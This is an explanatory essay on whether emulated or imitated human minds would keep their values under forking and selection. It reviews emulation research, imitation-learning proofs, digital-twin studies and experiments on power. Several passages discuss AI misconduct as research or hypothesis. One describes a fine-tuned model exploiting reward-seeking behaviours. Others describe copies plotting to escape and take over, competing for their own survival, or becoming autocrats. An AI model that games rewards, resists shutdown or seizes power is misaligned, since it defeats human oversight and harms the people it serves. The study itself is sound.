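# Would digital copies of human minds keep human values under copying and selection?

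## Human-derived minds and the argument about their values

A human-derived mind is software that is based on one person and acts as that person would. People could make one by copying the workings of the person's brain or by training a model to imitate the person's behaviour. Some researchers hope that such minds would be safer than other kinds of AI because they would start out with a human being's values. Whether they would stay safer depends on what people do with the software afterwards, and software is very easy to copy.

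Suppose a company makes a digital copy of a conscientious engineer. She checks her colleagues' calculations unprompted, refuses to sign off on designs she doubts, and goes home at six to her daughter. The company runs a thousand copies of her for a month and scores them on output. It deletes all but the best ten, makes a hundred copies of each of those, and starts again. After ten years, it has run 120 rounds and deleted nearly 119,000 copies. Every copy still running descends from copies that scored in the top one per cent in every round. Would this last generation still care about what the engineer cared about?

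The copies might not keep the engineer's values. A copy finishes sooner if it skips checks nobody asked for or no longer minds missing dinner. If such changes carry over into the next month's copies, they could accumulate over ten years of selection. But all the copies began as the same person. If the monthly ranking mostly reflects which copies got the easy jobs, the company is rewarding luck, and the engineer's character could remain largely intact.

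Forking a mind means starting several running copies from one saved state, after which each copy has its own experiences. Pruning means stopping or deleting copies that score worse than others. A template is a saved state used to start the next round of copies, and the company in the example picks ten templates a month. Value drift is any lasting change in what a mind or a population of minds values, whatever the cause. The engineer's own values would have changed over ten years at her desk, as ordinary people's do, so some of the change in her copies would be ordinary drift.

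### Emulation and imitation

An emulation is software that reproduces the causal workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. An imitation model learns from records of what a person said and did, without modeling the person's brain. In both cases, the biological person is the original.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between emulation and simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field. An emulation matches the original's outputs by running the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons. A simulation need only match the outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's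 brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there isn't one.

The same gap could appear with values. An imitation model trained on ten years of the engineer's design reviews would learn a lot about how she treats a doubtful weld, but almost nothing about what she would do with real power over other people.

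In practice the routes overlap. Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of copied minds, allows for an "upload" that is really a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. It would be trained on people in general and then fine-tuned on one individual, perhaps closely enough to track some patterns in that person's neural firing. Wyeth, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, proposes giving an imitation model recordings from the person's brain while it trains. The recordings would be current at first and then increasingly out of date, so that the model has to learn how the person decides and can't just read off a choice already made. A Stanford initiative plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about its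 feasibility and use.

### What "keeping human values" could mean

"Keeping human values" could mean at least three things. A copy might keep the engineer's own values, such as her love for her daughter, her pride in her profession and her scruples. It might keep to values that some ordinary person could hold, even if the engineer doesn't. Or it might remain safe for other people, which depends on how it would treat them rather than on whom it resembles.

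The engineer's copies could lose the engineer's own values and still be both normal and safe. After ten years, they might be driven and rather cold, live for the work, and not have thought about the daughter in a long time. Plenty of people are like that, and plenty of them are harmless.

Even if the copies still loved the daughter exactly as the engineer did, they could be dangerous to other children once they allocated a city's hospital beds. A mother who would do anything for her child is a familiar and decent sort of person, but a thousand copies of her in charge of the beds might put her child ahead of everybody else's.

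The copies could also end up with no wish for rest, no fear of deletion and no interests beyond other people's welfare. Hardly anyone alive is like that, yet these copies might be the safest. Dearnaley thinks that real safety would require an agent like this, so free of self-interest that it falls well outside the human range. On that view, keeping a copy human conflicts with making it safe. Wyeth rejects the general notion of "human values" and asks only whether one agent is aligned with one person.

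### The hopeful argument

People often make the case for human-derived minds in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The copy starts with the original's values.
2. Those values deserve trust.
3. Copying and selection do not change them much.
4. So human-derived minds are safer than de novo trained AI, meaning AI that developers make by training a network on data and tasks, without copying any particular person.

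The argument holds only if all of its premises are true. Someone who gives each of the first three an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all three are true at about 51%.

The conclusion also compares copies with trained AI, but none of the premises are about trained AI. Good values are neither necessary nor sufficient to make a copy the better choice, because that also depends on how bad the alternative is and whether developers can inspect and correct a trained AI more easily than a person.

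The word "values" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. Even if the copies stayed recognisably human, they might not be safe. Dearnaley's counterexample is Stalin, who had human desires like everyone else.

Wyeth, the most hopeful of the main writers, treats a faithful copy as proof that a more capable agent can share the aims of a less capable one. But Wyeth suspects that an emulation would drift from its original without deliberate countermeasures, and might end up caring about the original only a little. Dearnaley disputes the premise about trust, arguing that humans are not aligned with one another, and considers uploading much more dangerous than AI.

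The worry about selection is older than either essay. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argued that fast and cheap copying could once again make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force. However, in an interview, Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he expects emulations to start out with mostly the same range of desires as people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described futures in which unchecked evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating the forms of life worth caring about. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members sacrifice themselves for the group, and that such groups could raise the risk of somebody overriding human values.

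### Where brain emulation stands

Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or a mouse, or, by any strict definition, even a worm. Emulation involves recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring down to single synapses (a connectome), and building a computer model that fits both. Mapping has advanced the most. The table draws on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues and on a companion essay by the survey's project lead, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

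| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete, for about ten individuals | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; tracing and checking unfinished in late 2025 | Predict activity in an eye-movement circuit; follow moving scenery |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for a male and a female brain | Predict activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
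| Mouse | about 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Model selected regions of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Run feasibility tests on largely guessed wiring |

The most recent landmark is the map of a male fly's central nervous system, which was already available in 2025 and was published in full in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. It covers 166,000 neurons across the brain and nerve cord, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* (2026).

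Modellers need much more than a wiring map to reproduce a working brain. The map shows which cells connect, but most maps contain little of the chemistry that sets how strongly and how fast the cells respond. Modellers have to fill that in from recordings, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons.

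Schons describes the best fly work of 2024, in which a group at UC Berkeley took the fly's real wiring, sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The firing patterns matched recordings from living flies reasonably well, and the model completed a single act of feeding and grooming. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to get this result, and the model did not fly, socialise, sing or learn. The lack of learning matters most for the engineer. Without it the model cannot drift, so it offers no evidence about how an emulation would change over years of work.

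In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model of over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, connected to a fly body in a physics simulator, that produced several behaviours. Two weeks later, The Transmitter reported in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that other researchers had used a neural network based on a worm's connectome to drive a digital fly's body. If a network based on a worm can make a fly's body walk, then walking is weak evidence that a model has captured the fly. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

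Results at human scale are even more limited. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120th of real speed. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan whose resolution was around a million times too coarse to show a single cell's width.

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These estimates are very uncertain. The costs could be up to ten times as high, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, also estimated that human emulation was a few decades away, but Anton Arkhipov,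 a co-author of the survey, works there, so this is hardly an independent estimate. Schons adds that the first human emulations will probably be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. An emulation of a particular engineer, with her memories and values, would take longer.

Few AI forecasters now expect AI to take that long to match human experts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. AI has already reduced the labour of tracing neurons, and better AI would help these researchers more, but Schons doubts that it can speed up the whole process. Much of the work is handling tissue, which is limited by the speed of chemical reactions and takes dozens of steps, each of which must succeed before the next can start. Schons started working on emulation hoping it would help align AI with human values,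 but is less sure of that now because AI is advancing so fast.

So emulations will probably arrive too late to be the first very capable digital minds. But the hopeful argument still matters for decisions that come sooner. Wyeth sees a path in which the world pauses the more dangerous kinds of AI research and runs emulations during the pause. How useful that pause would be depends on whether the emulations stay trustworthy. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon treats emulation as something that might help in building safe AI but not as a stable place to stop.

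Building an imitation model, meanwhile, requires no advances in neuroscience. Anyone with an open language model and a few years of one person's messages can fine-tune a crude one today. It may be a poor likeness, for the reasons the diary example shows. But because it is a file, its owner can already copy it a thousand times, score the copies on their work, keep the ten best and train the next round on what those ten produced.

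## Does a copy start with the original's values?

The hopeful argument starts by assuming that a copy of the engineer cares about what she cares about, at least on its first day. The two kinds of human-derived mind could fail to meet this assumption in different ways. An emulation might start with her values but drift from them over the following months, because it learns from experience by slightly different rules than her brain does. An imitation model might give her answer to every question anyone has thought to ask, but do something she never would in a situation nobody recorded.

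### Fast dynamics and slow rules

A brain works on several timescales at once. Within milliseconds, a neuron adds up its inputs and either fires or doesn't. Over seconds, the synapses (the junctions between neurons) briefly strengthen or weaken. Over minutes and hours, experience makes longer-lasting changes to their strength, and over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. The fast processes determine what the engineer does next, while the slow ones determine what her brain will be like next year.

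Neuroscientists understand the fast processes much better than the slow ones. For decades they have had good equations for how signals travel through a neuron. The slow processes depend on chemistry inside the cell, including genes switching on and off and the cell building new proteins. Existing models of synaptic change match results from particular kinds of laboratory stimulation, but nobody knows whether they hold for a brain during everyday activity. To check, researchers would have to follow large numbers of synapses in a living brain for days, but the methods that show a whole circuit in enough detail destroy the tissue, so they can produce only one picture of each brain.

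The fast processes also seem to tolerate more error. People who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and talk, whereas small chemical differences affect learning and mood. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, give the example of COMT, a gene for a protein that breaks down dopamine at the front of the brain. A common variant of the gene is associated with better working memory. Antidepressants that act on serotonin change how people process emotion, benzodiazepines make it harder to form new memories, and lack of sleep interferes with forming lasting memories of the day's events.

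An engineer who starts taking an antidepressant still knows her job, recognises her daughter and talks sense. But she may get less upset than she used to, and after a year of reacting differently she may also want different things. An emulation of her with slightly wrong rules for synaptic change could change in a similar way. Suppose its synapses strengthen a little too readily after a fright. On the first day, the copy refuses to sign off on a doubtful weld, just as she would. Then a client shouts at it about the delay. The engineer would have been annoyed for an evening, but the copy stays wary of clients for months, and after a few such episodes it starts signing off on work to avoid arguments. Nothing about it seems broken, because a person might become timid in the same way.

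The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks the trouble could start earlier, because a wiring map leaves out hormones and neuromodulators, substances such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave (*Everything and More*, 2022). In the worm *C. elegans*, neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse, and they can silence a whole circuit. In people, a drug can bring on sleep, calm or excitement within minutes, probably without changing any connections. So a copy made from the wiring alone might have the engineer's knowledge without her motivation.

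Mandelbaum also argues, more radically, that an emulation might want nothing at all. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and according to one theory of consciousness, only the right biological machinery can produce feelings. An emulation that wanted nothing wouldn't do any work for the company either. Mandelbaum doesn't claim that the theory is true, only that nobody has ruled it out.

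Mandelbaum's argument about drugs and hormones doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness, but it only counts against copies made from little more than a wiring map. A copy could include more detail; Linssen and Koene note that a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation considered eleven levels, going down to individual molecules. More detail requires more scanning and computing, so Mandelbaum's argument implies that a faithful copy would be more expensive and further off. That would give companies a reason to sell cheaper, less faithful copies.

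### What a fidelity test could establish

Linssen and Koene, of Carboncopies, define an emulation's fidelity as how closely it matches the person it came from, and they propose measuring it with a large set of tests. Some compare neural activity, such as how often neurons fire and how closely groups of them synchronize. Others are ordinary psychological tests of memory, planning, language and social understanding, along with questions about the person's own past. The score measures resemblance rather than ability, so a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic too.

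They don't think passing the tests would settle the matter. Nobody has agreed on a standard set, and they consider even a comprehensive one "necessary, but not sufficient". They also expect a person's needs, desires and goals to shift simply because the person has left a body behind, so they suggest testing straight after the upload to separate copying errors from the person's reaction to being uploaded.

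A first-day test could catch mistakes in the scan, but it would miss a wrong learning rule, because the copy hasn't learned anything yet. If the testers wait six months, the effects of the wrong rule will show up, mixed with the effects of six months of life as software. To tell them apart, the testers need to know how the engineer herself would have changed. They could compare the copy with her if she were still alive, but the most likely route to emulation involves slicing up the brain. They could partly make up for this by testing her repeatedly for some years before the scan, to learn how she usually changes after a setback, a promotion or a quarrel. Researchers could also check the learning rules in animals first, by seeing whether emulated mice acquire and lose fears at the same rate as living ones.

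Most of these tests measure what a mind can do, and a copy could match the engineer on all of them while caring about different things. A test of values would have to put something at stake. For example, the engineer might face a real choice between a bonus and reporting a colleague's mistake when she thinks nobody is checking. The copy would later face a similar choice, also without knowing it was a test, and another after a year. If it kept choosing as she did, that would be decent evidence that it had kept her honesty in this kind of choice. It would be weak evidence about how the copy would behave if it controlled a city's hospital beds, because nobody can test the engineer on that either.

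### Learning a person by prediction

Developers train an imitation model to predict what the person will do. The model gets a situation from the engineer's records, such as an email asking her to sign something off by five o'clock, and assigns a probability to each thing she might do next. The training program then penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what she actually did. When she refused, the penalty is 3.9 for a model that gave refusal a 2% probability and 0.7 for one that gave it 50%. The program adjusts the model slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process with other cases millions of times.

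This procedure does not specify the engineer's values. The hope is that a model can't predict her very well without containing something that does the same job as those values. If the model then does only what she would probably do, it should be about as safe as she is.

The model's mistakes compound. If it sends one email that she would never have sent, the project takes a different course, and the model soon faces situations unlike any in her records, where its predictions are worse. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a learner designed for this problem. It never stops learning, and it queries the human when its predictions are uncertain.

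Their learner starts with a huge collection of candidate models of the person and gives each one a weight, which rises or falls according to how well the candidate predicts what the person does. At every step, it keeps only the candidates whose weight is high enough to take seriously. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any serious candidate gives to that action, and it takes the action with that probability. When the candidates disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and the learner spends whatever is left over on asking:

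$$P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_{a} \min_{\pi} \pi(a)$$

Here *a* stands for any possible action and π for any serious candidate. Suppose two candidates remain for the engineer. One gives a 90% chance that she signs and a 10% chance that she refuses, and the other gives 20% and 80%. The lower of the two probabilities is 20% for signing and 10% for refusing, so the learner signs 20% of the time, refuses 10% of the time and asks her the other 70%. If both candidates gave 90% and 10%, the learner would never ask.

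They tried a small version with an imaginary travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The learner had about half a million candidate models of the agent. A client would quit once it became clear that the recommendations no longer followed the client's tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit. (Most of the steps involved no client, so the rate of asking per recommendation was higher than it looks.)

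Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the learner asks less and less often, and that its choices converge on the person's. They also prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge the whole time, it stays unlikely with the learner in charge. So if the engineer would almost never falsify a safety record, neither would the learner. Their result also covers situations in which nothing resets, whereas earlier theory covered only tasks that restart, like a driving simulator that supplies a new car after each crash.

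The proofs rest on some demanding assumptions:

- One of the candidates must be exactly right about the person. The paper concedes that this is often unrealistic, because a computer model of someone will always be off by a bit.
- The cut-off for taking a candidate seriously must be lower than the weight that the true candidate had at the start. Nobody knows that weight, since nobody knows which candidate is true.
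- The world must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The engineer's clients would have to treat the model's emails just as they treat hers.

The person also has to stay available. A thousand copies of the engineer would all be consulting her, mostly when something new had happened. The bound on bad events is also very loose. With the settings from the travel agency, it rules nothing out unless the agent's own chance of causing the event is so small that writing it as a decimal would take more than a hundred trillion zeros. The learner did far better than that in practice, so the theorem is best read as showing that safe imitation is possible in principle.

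The result is worse if the predictor cannot ask and has to act on its best guess in new situations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines an ideal predictor of this kind. For any candidate model of the engineer, there is a second model that behaves identically until something unprecedented happens, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Both predict her entire record equally well, so past data cannot favour either. The second program is a few lines longer, so it starts with somewhat less weight, but it loses no further weight relative to the first. The predictor therefore has to keep some probability on reward-seeking behaviour that the engineer would never show.

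A small probability might do little harm if developers left the model alone, but they usually train a predictor further to earn reward, with a penalty for straying too far from its original predictions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the penalty for switching to the reward-seeking behaviour can be small, and that collecting more data on the person hardly helps. When they trained the language model Mixtral in this way, it exploited simple behaviours to which the original predictor still gave some probability. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose the learner that asks for help as a remedy, but they couldn't test it because its exact form needs far too much computing.

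The company with the thousand engineers would have the same problem if it trained a model to imitate the original engineer's emails and then trained it again to increase its output. After the first stage, the model could still do some things she would never do, and the second stage would reinforce any of those that increased output.

### Predicting a person and being one

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has a more basic objection, which Wyeth reports in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. He argues that an alien actress who has to predict everything a person does must be smarter than that person. The engineer answering an email only has to write one reply, but a predictor has to work out how likely each of a vast number of replies was. It could simulate her many times and count how often each reply came up, but unless the reply was very short, hardly any of the simulated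 ones would match it word for word. Predicting one word at a time is easier, but the predictor still has to allow for what it can't see, such as whether she slept badly or what a colleague told her at lunch.

Predicting what an engineer would say is harder than being her, and training a model to do it selects whatever predicts her best. That might be a more capable mind, quite unlike hers, that is very good at working out what she would say. In familiar situations, nobody would notice the difference. In an unfamiliar one, a simulation of her brain would still respond as she would, because the same simulated brain would be handling the new problem. We have no such reason to expect this of a different mind that had learned to predict her.

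Wyeth accepts the argument but adds that such a predictor may have no long-term aims beyond predicting well. Wyeth replies that if the engineer's choice followed with certainty from what the model could see, one run of a simulation would predict it correctly, and predicting her would be no harder than being her. Brain recordings move the model closer to that case because they reveal many of the hidden causes of her choices. Wyeth hopes that if prediction became easy enough, training would produce a plain simulation of the person at least as readily as an actress playing her. Wyeth also insists on training the model from scratch, because a fine-tuned large language model would start with a great deal of ability that the person never had.

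Wyeth's proposal is a sketch with no experiment behind it, and Wyeth acknowledges its gaps. Wyeth suspects that imitation learning with very large networks is unsafe by default, and claims only that some safe method should exist. The main gap is a theory of how such models generalise to new situations. The theory would have to cover a person who is still learning, so it would have to account for the slow learning rules that make emulation hard. A reader objected that machine learning models notoriously perform poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Wyeth replied that this was rapidly improving in practice. That is true of many tasks, but it gives little assurance that a model would copy one person's scruples accurately.

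In a later note, Wyeth says the outside world is the biggest obstacle. Recordings of the engineer's brain don't contain the email that is about to arrive, so a model that has to predict her next hour must also predict her clients, and ends up learning about much more than her. To avoid this, the developers would have to give the model everything that reaches her from outside, which probably means recording her in a specially built environment. Wyeth doesn't know how hard that would be. Such an environment also seems a poor place to learn how she behaves on a building site.

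### Digital twins of real people

Researchers have already tried a much cruder method on thousands of people. They put a person's interview or survey answers into the prompt of a general language model and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a paper on twins made from socio-economic survey data, describes any such twin as a "lossy representation" because no set of inputs captures a whole person. People aren't perfectly consistent, so researchers often ask them the same questions again about two weeks later and compare the twin's accuracy with how accurately the person reproduces their own earlier answers.

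Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money, in which they could share, trust or cheat. The first version of the study reported that AI simulations of the participants, or "twins", matched their survey answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers when surveyed again. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports fuller results.

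| What the model knew | Survey answers matched | Correlation on personality traits | Average error in money games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The best twins' survey score is 92% of the participants' own consistency, but giving everybody the most common answer already matches 59.3% of answers, or 75% of that consistency. The twins covered about two thirds of the distance between that baseline and the real person, which is impressive for two hours of talk and a questionnaire. They also picked up something individual, since the best twins agreed with their own person more often than with a generic simulation.

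In the money games, by contrast, knowing more about the person didn't help at all, and no twin did better than guessing the average choice every time. Twins with interviews and surveys even ranked people slightly worse than twins with demographics only, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 against 0.56. The participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.90, so there was a stable pattern to predict. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is involved.

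For the public dataset *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over several weeks, which took each person almost two and a half hours, and then repeated some of the questions. People matched their own earlier answers with 82% accuracy. Their digital twins, simulated by a language model, reached about 72%, or 88% of the people's own accuracy. However, the test questions came from well-known experiments, and the model's training data probably included descriptions of them.

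Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, dealt with this by inviting the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, many of them designed for the project. 1,784 people took part. The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of accuracy where 1 means a perfect match, while random answers scored 0.629. A model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734. One that knew only basic demographics scored 0.746, which is not statistically different from the twins' score. Giving the twins 500 answers about someone's personality, reasoning and preferences had added almost no accuracy.

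The correlation across people between a person's answer and their twin's averaged 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. With demographics only, the average was 0.15, so the additional information helped somewhat in telling people apart. Peng and colleagues also tried other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best set-up reached 0.23.

Some of the difference between the two groups' results comes from the tasks. Park and colleagues estimate that interviews about people's lives state the answer outright for about one survey question in ten and give grounds for inferring it for about four in ten. The interviews offer fewer hints about how people will respond in new experiments. Newer models and richer interviews have probably helped as well, so 0.20 may not be a ceiling. So far, though, the newest results show improvement on what people say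 about themselves but not on what they do with money.

### From matching answers to matching values

Even if twins improved until they matched people's answers as well as people match their own, the engineer's twin could still differ from her in a way that matters. When she gives a different answer two weeks later, the change is mostly as likely to go one way as the other, but a twin's errors tend to go in a consistent direction. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers were closer to those of the generic model than to those of the people they were supposed to copy. The twins trusted strangers more than the real people did, accepted hiring algorithms more readily and were more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. Their answers also tracked people's less closely on questions where one answer looks more respectable than the others.

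In the money games, the twins in the study by Park and colleagues tended to choose whatever earned the most. The two results came from different models doing different tasks, so they can't be combined into a description of one copy. But a copy with both tendencies would be a poor colleague, since it would express generous opinions and act selfishly when money was involved. When the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' choices, the twins gave too much instead. All the forks of one twin would share its bias, so a company couldn't remove the bias by averaging a thousand of them.

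Answers also come from ordinary situations, where people with different values often make the same choices. An engineer who checks welds because she doesn't want anybody to get hurt will give the same answers as one who checks them because she is afraid of being sued. Their behaviour would differ once there was no risk of being sued. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that the records can't distinguish two models of a person that differ only after something new happens. Becoming one of a thousand copies in a data centre would be very different from anything in the engineer's records.

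An accurate emulation would have the advantage of not needing a record of how the engineer behaves when the lawyers aren't there, because whatever makes her check the welds would have been copied with the rest of her brain. This advantage depends on copying the brain's chemistry correctly as well as its wiring, and it may last only a few months if the learning rules are wrong.

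## Can a faithful copy of a decent person be trusted?

Suppose the scan works, the learning rules are right and the copy of the engineer has all her values. The hopeful argument still holds only if those values deserve trust. She has earned people's trust while working under a boss and a professional body that can strike her off, alongside colleagues about as capable as she is. Her copy might work without any of these.

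### Having human values and caring about other people

A person can have human values without caring about other people's interests, so a loving mother in charge of a city's hospital beds could be dangerous to other children. If two mothers each want the last bed for their own child, they are in conflict because they have the same desire.

Dearnaley thinks that people who expect uploads to be safe because they would have human values have missed this difference. Wanting what is good for others as much as they want it themselves is so unusual that we have a special word for it, love, and even excellent parents don't fully manage it. If people were aligned with one another, they would never have needed locks or police. Very few autocrats have served their citizens well, though Dearnaley concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample of people.

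Most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, so Dearnaley doesn't expect an upload to be as bad as an AI with no regard for people. But in ordinary life, people also behave well because behaving badly is risky. A thief may go to prison, and a bully's victims may join forces against him. Nobody is so much cleverer than everyone else that they can ignore these risks for long. When we call someone decent, we have usually only seen how they behave when they face such risks.

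A digital mind could run faster than the people investigating it, keep backups and make more copies of itself. Dearnaley fears that even a very moral person with these advantages might become an autocrat who manages everyone's life for their own good. A less moral person wouldn't give up power in exchange for luxury, even though virtual palaces would cost almost nothing, because dictators also want obedience, admiration and houses for their relatives, and they make so many enemies that retiring isn't safe.

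This argument is stronger against copying people at random than against copying the engineer. We lock our doors because a few people would steal, so our use of locks is not evidence about her. To apply the argument to a carefully chosen person, we need to know how much a decent person's conduct depends on her circumstances.

### Loyalty to the original

Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* starts with the narrower question of whether a copy would treat its own original well, and defines two possible answers. *Weak upload sufficiency* means that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. *Strong upload sufficiency* means that near-perfect alignment is possible, and that the emulation can even pursue what the original wanted before the scan without giving its own welfare any special weight.

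Wyeth is confident about the weak version. Suppose the engineer's copy became the most powerful agent in the world and had a comfortable virtual home on secure hardware. It would presumably still not want her dead, and would use some of its power to protect her and improve her life.

Bad treatment could change that. If she made her copy work constantly for no reward, it might plot to escape and take over her life, which it remembers as its own. Wyeth also accepts that a copy running 10,000 times faster than its surroundings might go insane. If the copy asked the engineer a question at five in the afternoon and she replied at nine the next morning, it would experience a wait of 18 years. Wyeth thinks any competent scheme would avoid this. But a company that pays for computers and sells what its copies produce has a reason to run the copies fast and give them little time off.

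Wyeth believes the strong version is roughly true of some people and false of others. A copy who was very sentimental about their original might serve them faithfully in nearly all circumstances short of torture, but a copy whose values centred on themselves probably wouldn't. A completely selfless person's copy would be loyal to the original's aims, but so might a copy of any friend who shared those aims.

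Even perfect loyalty of this kind protects only one person. Everyone else's safety would depend on how much the engineer cared about them, or on other minds that could stop her copy.

### When two minds both mean "me"

Wyeth calls self-centred values *indexical* because they refer to whoever has them, much as "here" refers to wherever the speaker is. The engineer's desire for a bridge to be safe can be satisfied no matter who builds it, but her desire to build it herself is satisfied only if she does. Wyeth gives the personal example of wanting to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, not just wanting somebody to solve them.

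Copying leaves the engineer's wish for a safe bridge alone, and both copies will work towards it. But her wish to go on living splits in two. Suppose there is room on the server for only one copy, and that each values its own survival at 10 and its twin's at 3:

| | Value to copy A | Value to copy B |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps running | 10 | 3 |
| B keeps running | 3 | 10 |

The two copies have the same values in that both follow the rule "10 for me, 3 for my twin". They want different things because "me" refers to a different mind in each. A better scan wouldn't help, since the copying made no mistake.

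The engineer could try to settle the matter before the fork, when she doesn't yet know which copy she will be. Agreeing to a coin toss is worth 6.5 to her, the average of 10 and 3, which is better than a fight that might wreck the server. After the toss, though, the loser gets 3 by keeping the agreement and 10 by successfully breaking it. Whether the loser keeps it depends on how much the engineer hates breaking her word. In the company's monthly ranking, 990 out of a thousand copies would be in the loser's position.

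The conflict would be much smaller for someone like Wyeth, who expects to care about both versions almost equally after a split and whose numbers might be 10 and 9. Nobody can check such a prediction yet, and it's easier to feel generous towards a copy before it exists. Strong sufficiency would require even more of a self-centred person's copy, which would have to keep thinking of "my" interests as those of the person in the scanner.

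The engineer's love for her daughter contains both kinds of value. Every copy would want the girl to be safe and happy, and they could cooperate on that. But each would also remember being her mother and want to be the one who has dinner with her.

### Does power change people or reveal them?

Powerful people might behave badly because power changed them, or because people who behave badly are more eager to gain power. Experimenters can separate these explanations by assigning power at random.

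Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, did this with Swiss business students and real money. In their first experiment, 162 students acted as leaders and decided how much they and their followers would earn. A leader could leave the pay as it was, give up a little so that the follower got more, or take an extra 50 points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost the followers 180.

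With one follower and three options, leaders had a 39% chance of choosing an option that enriched them at the group's expense. Adding an option raised this to 59%, adding followers raised it to 61%, and adding both raised it to 78%.

The second experiment had 168 leaders, who made 15 decisions each. Beforehand, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do and announced the results. Only about 3% endorsed the selfish choice. A random group of leaders then received more power, in the form of two more followers after the fifth decision and the fourth option after the tenth. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish choice in the poll, 47% of those with low power never made it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those with high power.

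People who had scored as more honest on a personality questionnaire weeks earlier behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of gaining power. Bendahan and colleagues had expected it to, partly because DeCelles and colleagues (2012) had found that power made people more selfish mainly when morality mattered little to how they saw themselves. The effect of power was also more than twice as strong in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low levels. If an emulation were detailed enough to include hormones, its developers would have to choose its testosterone level.

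Random assignment rules out the possibility that selfish people sought the power, but it doesn't show that power changed anybody's values. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain, and someone with stable values might turn down 50 points and accept 150. The extra followers also made selfishness look less harmful, because the group's total loss stayed the same and each of three followers lost 20 points where a single follower would have lost 60. In the second experiment, adding followers had a small and uncertain effect, and most of the change came with the fourth option.

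It makes little difference to the second premise whether power changes people's values or only tempts them more. The engineer has never had the chance to get rich at a city's expense, so neither she nor anyone else knows what she would do. Given that chance, a copy with exactly her values could behave worse than she ever has.

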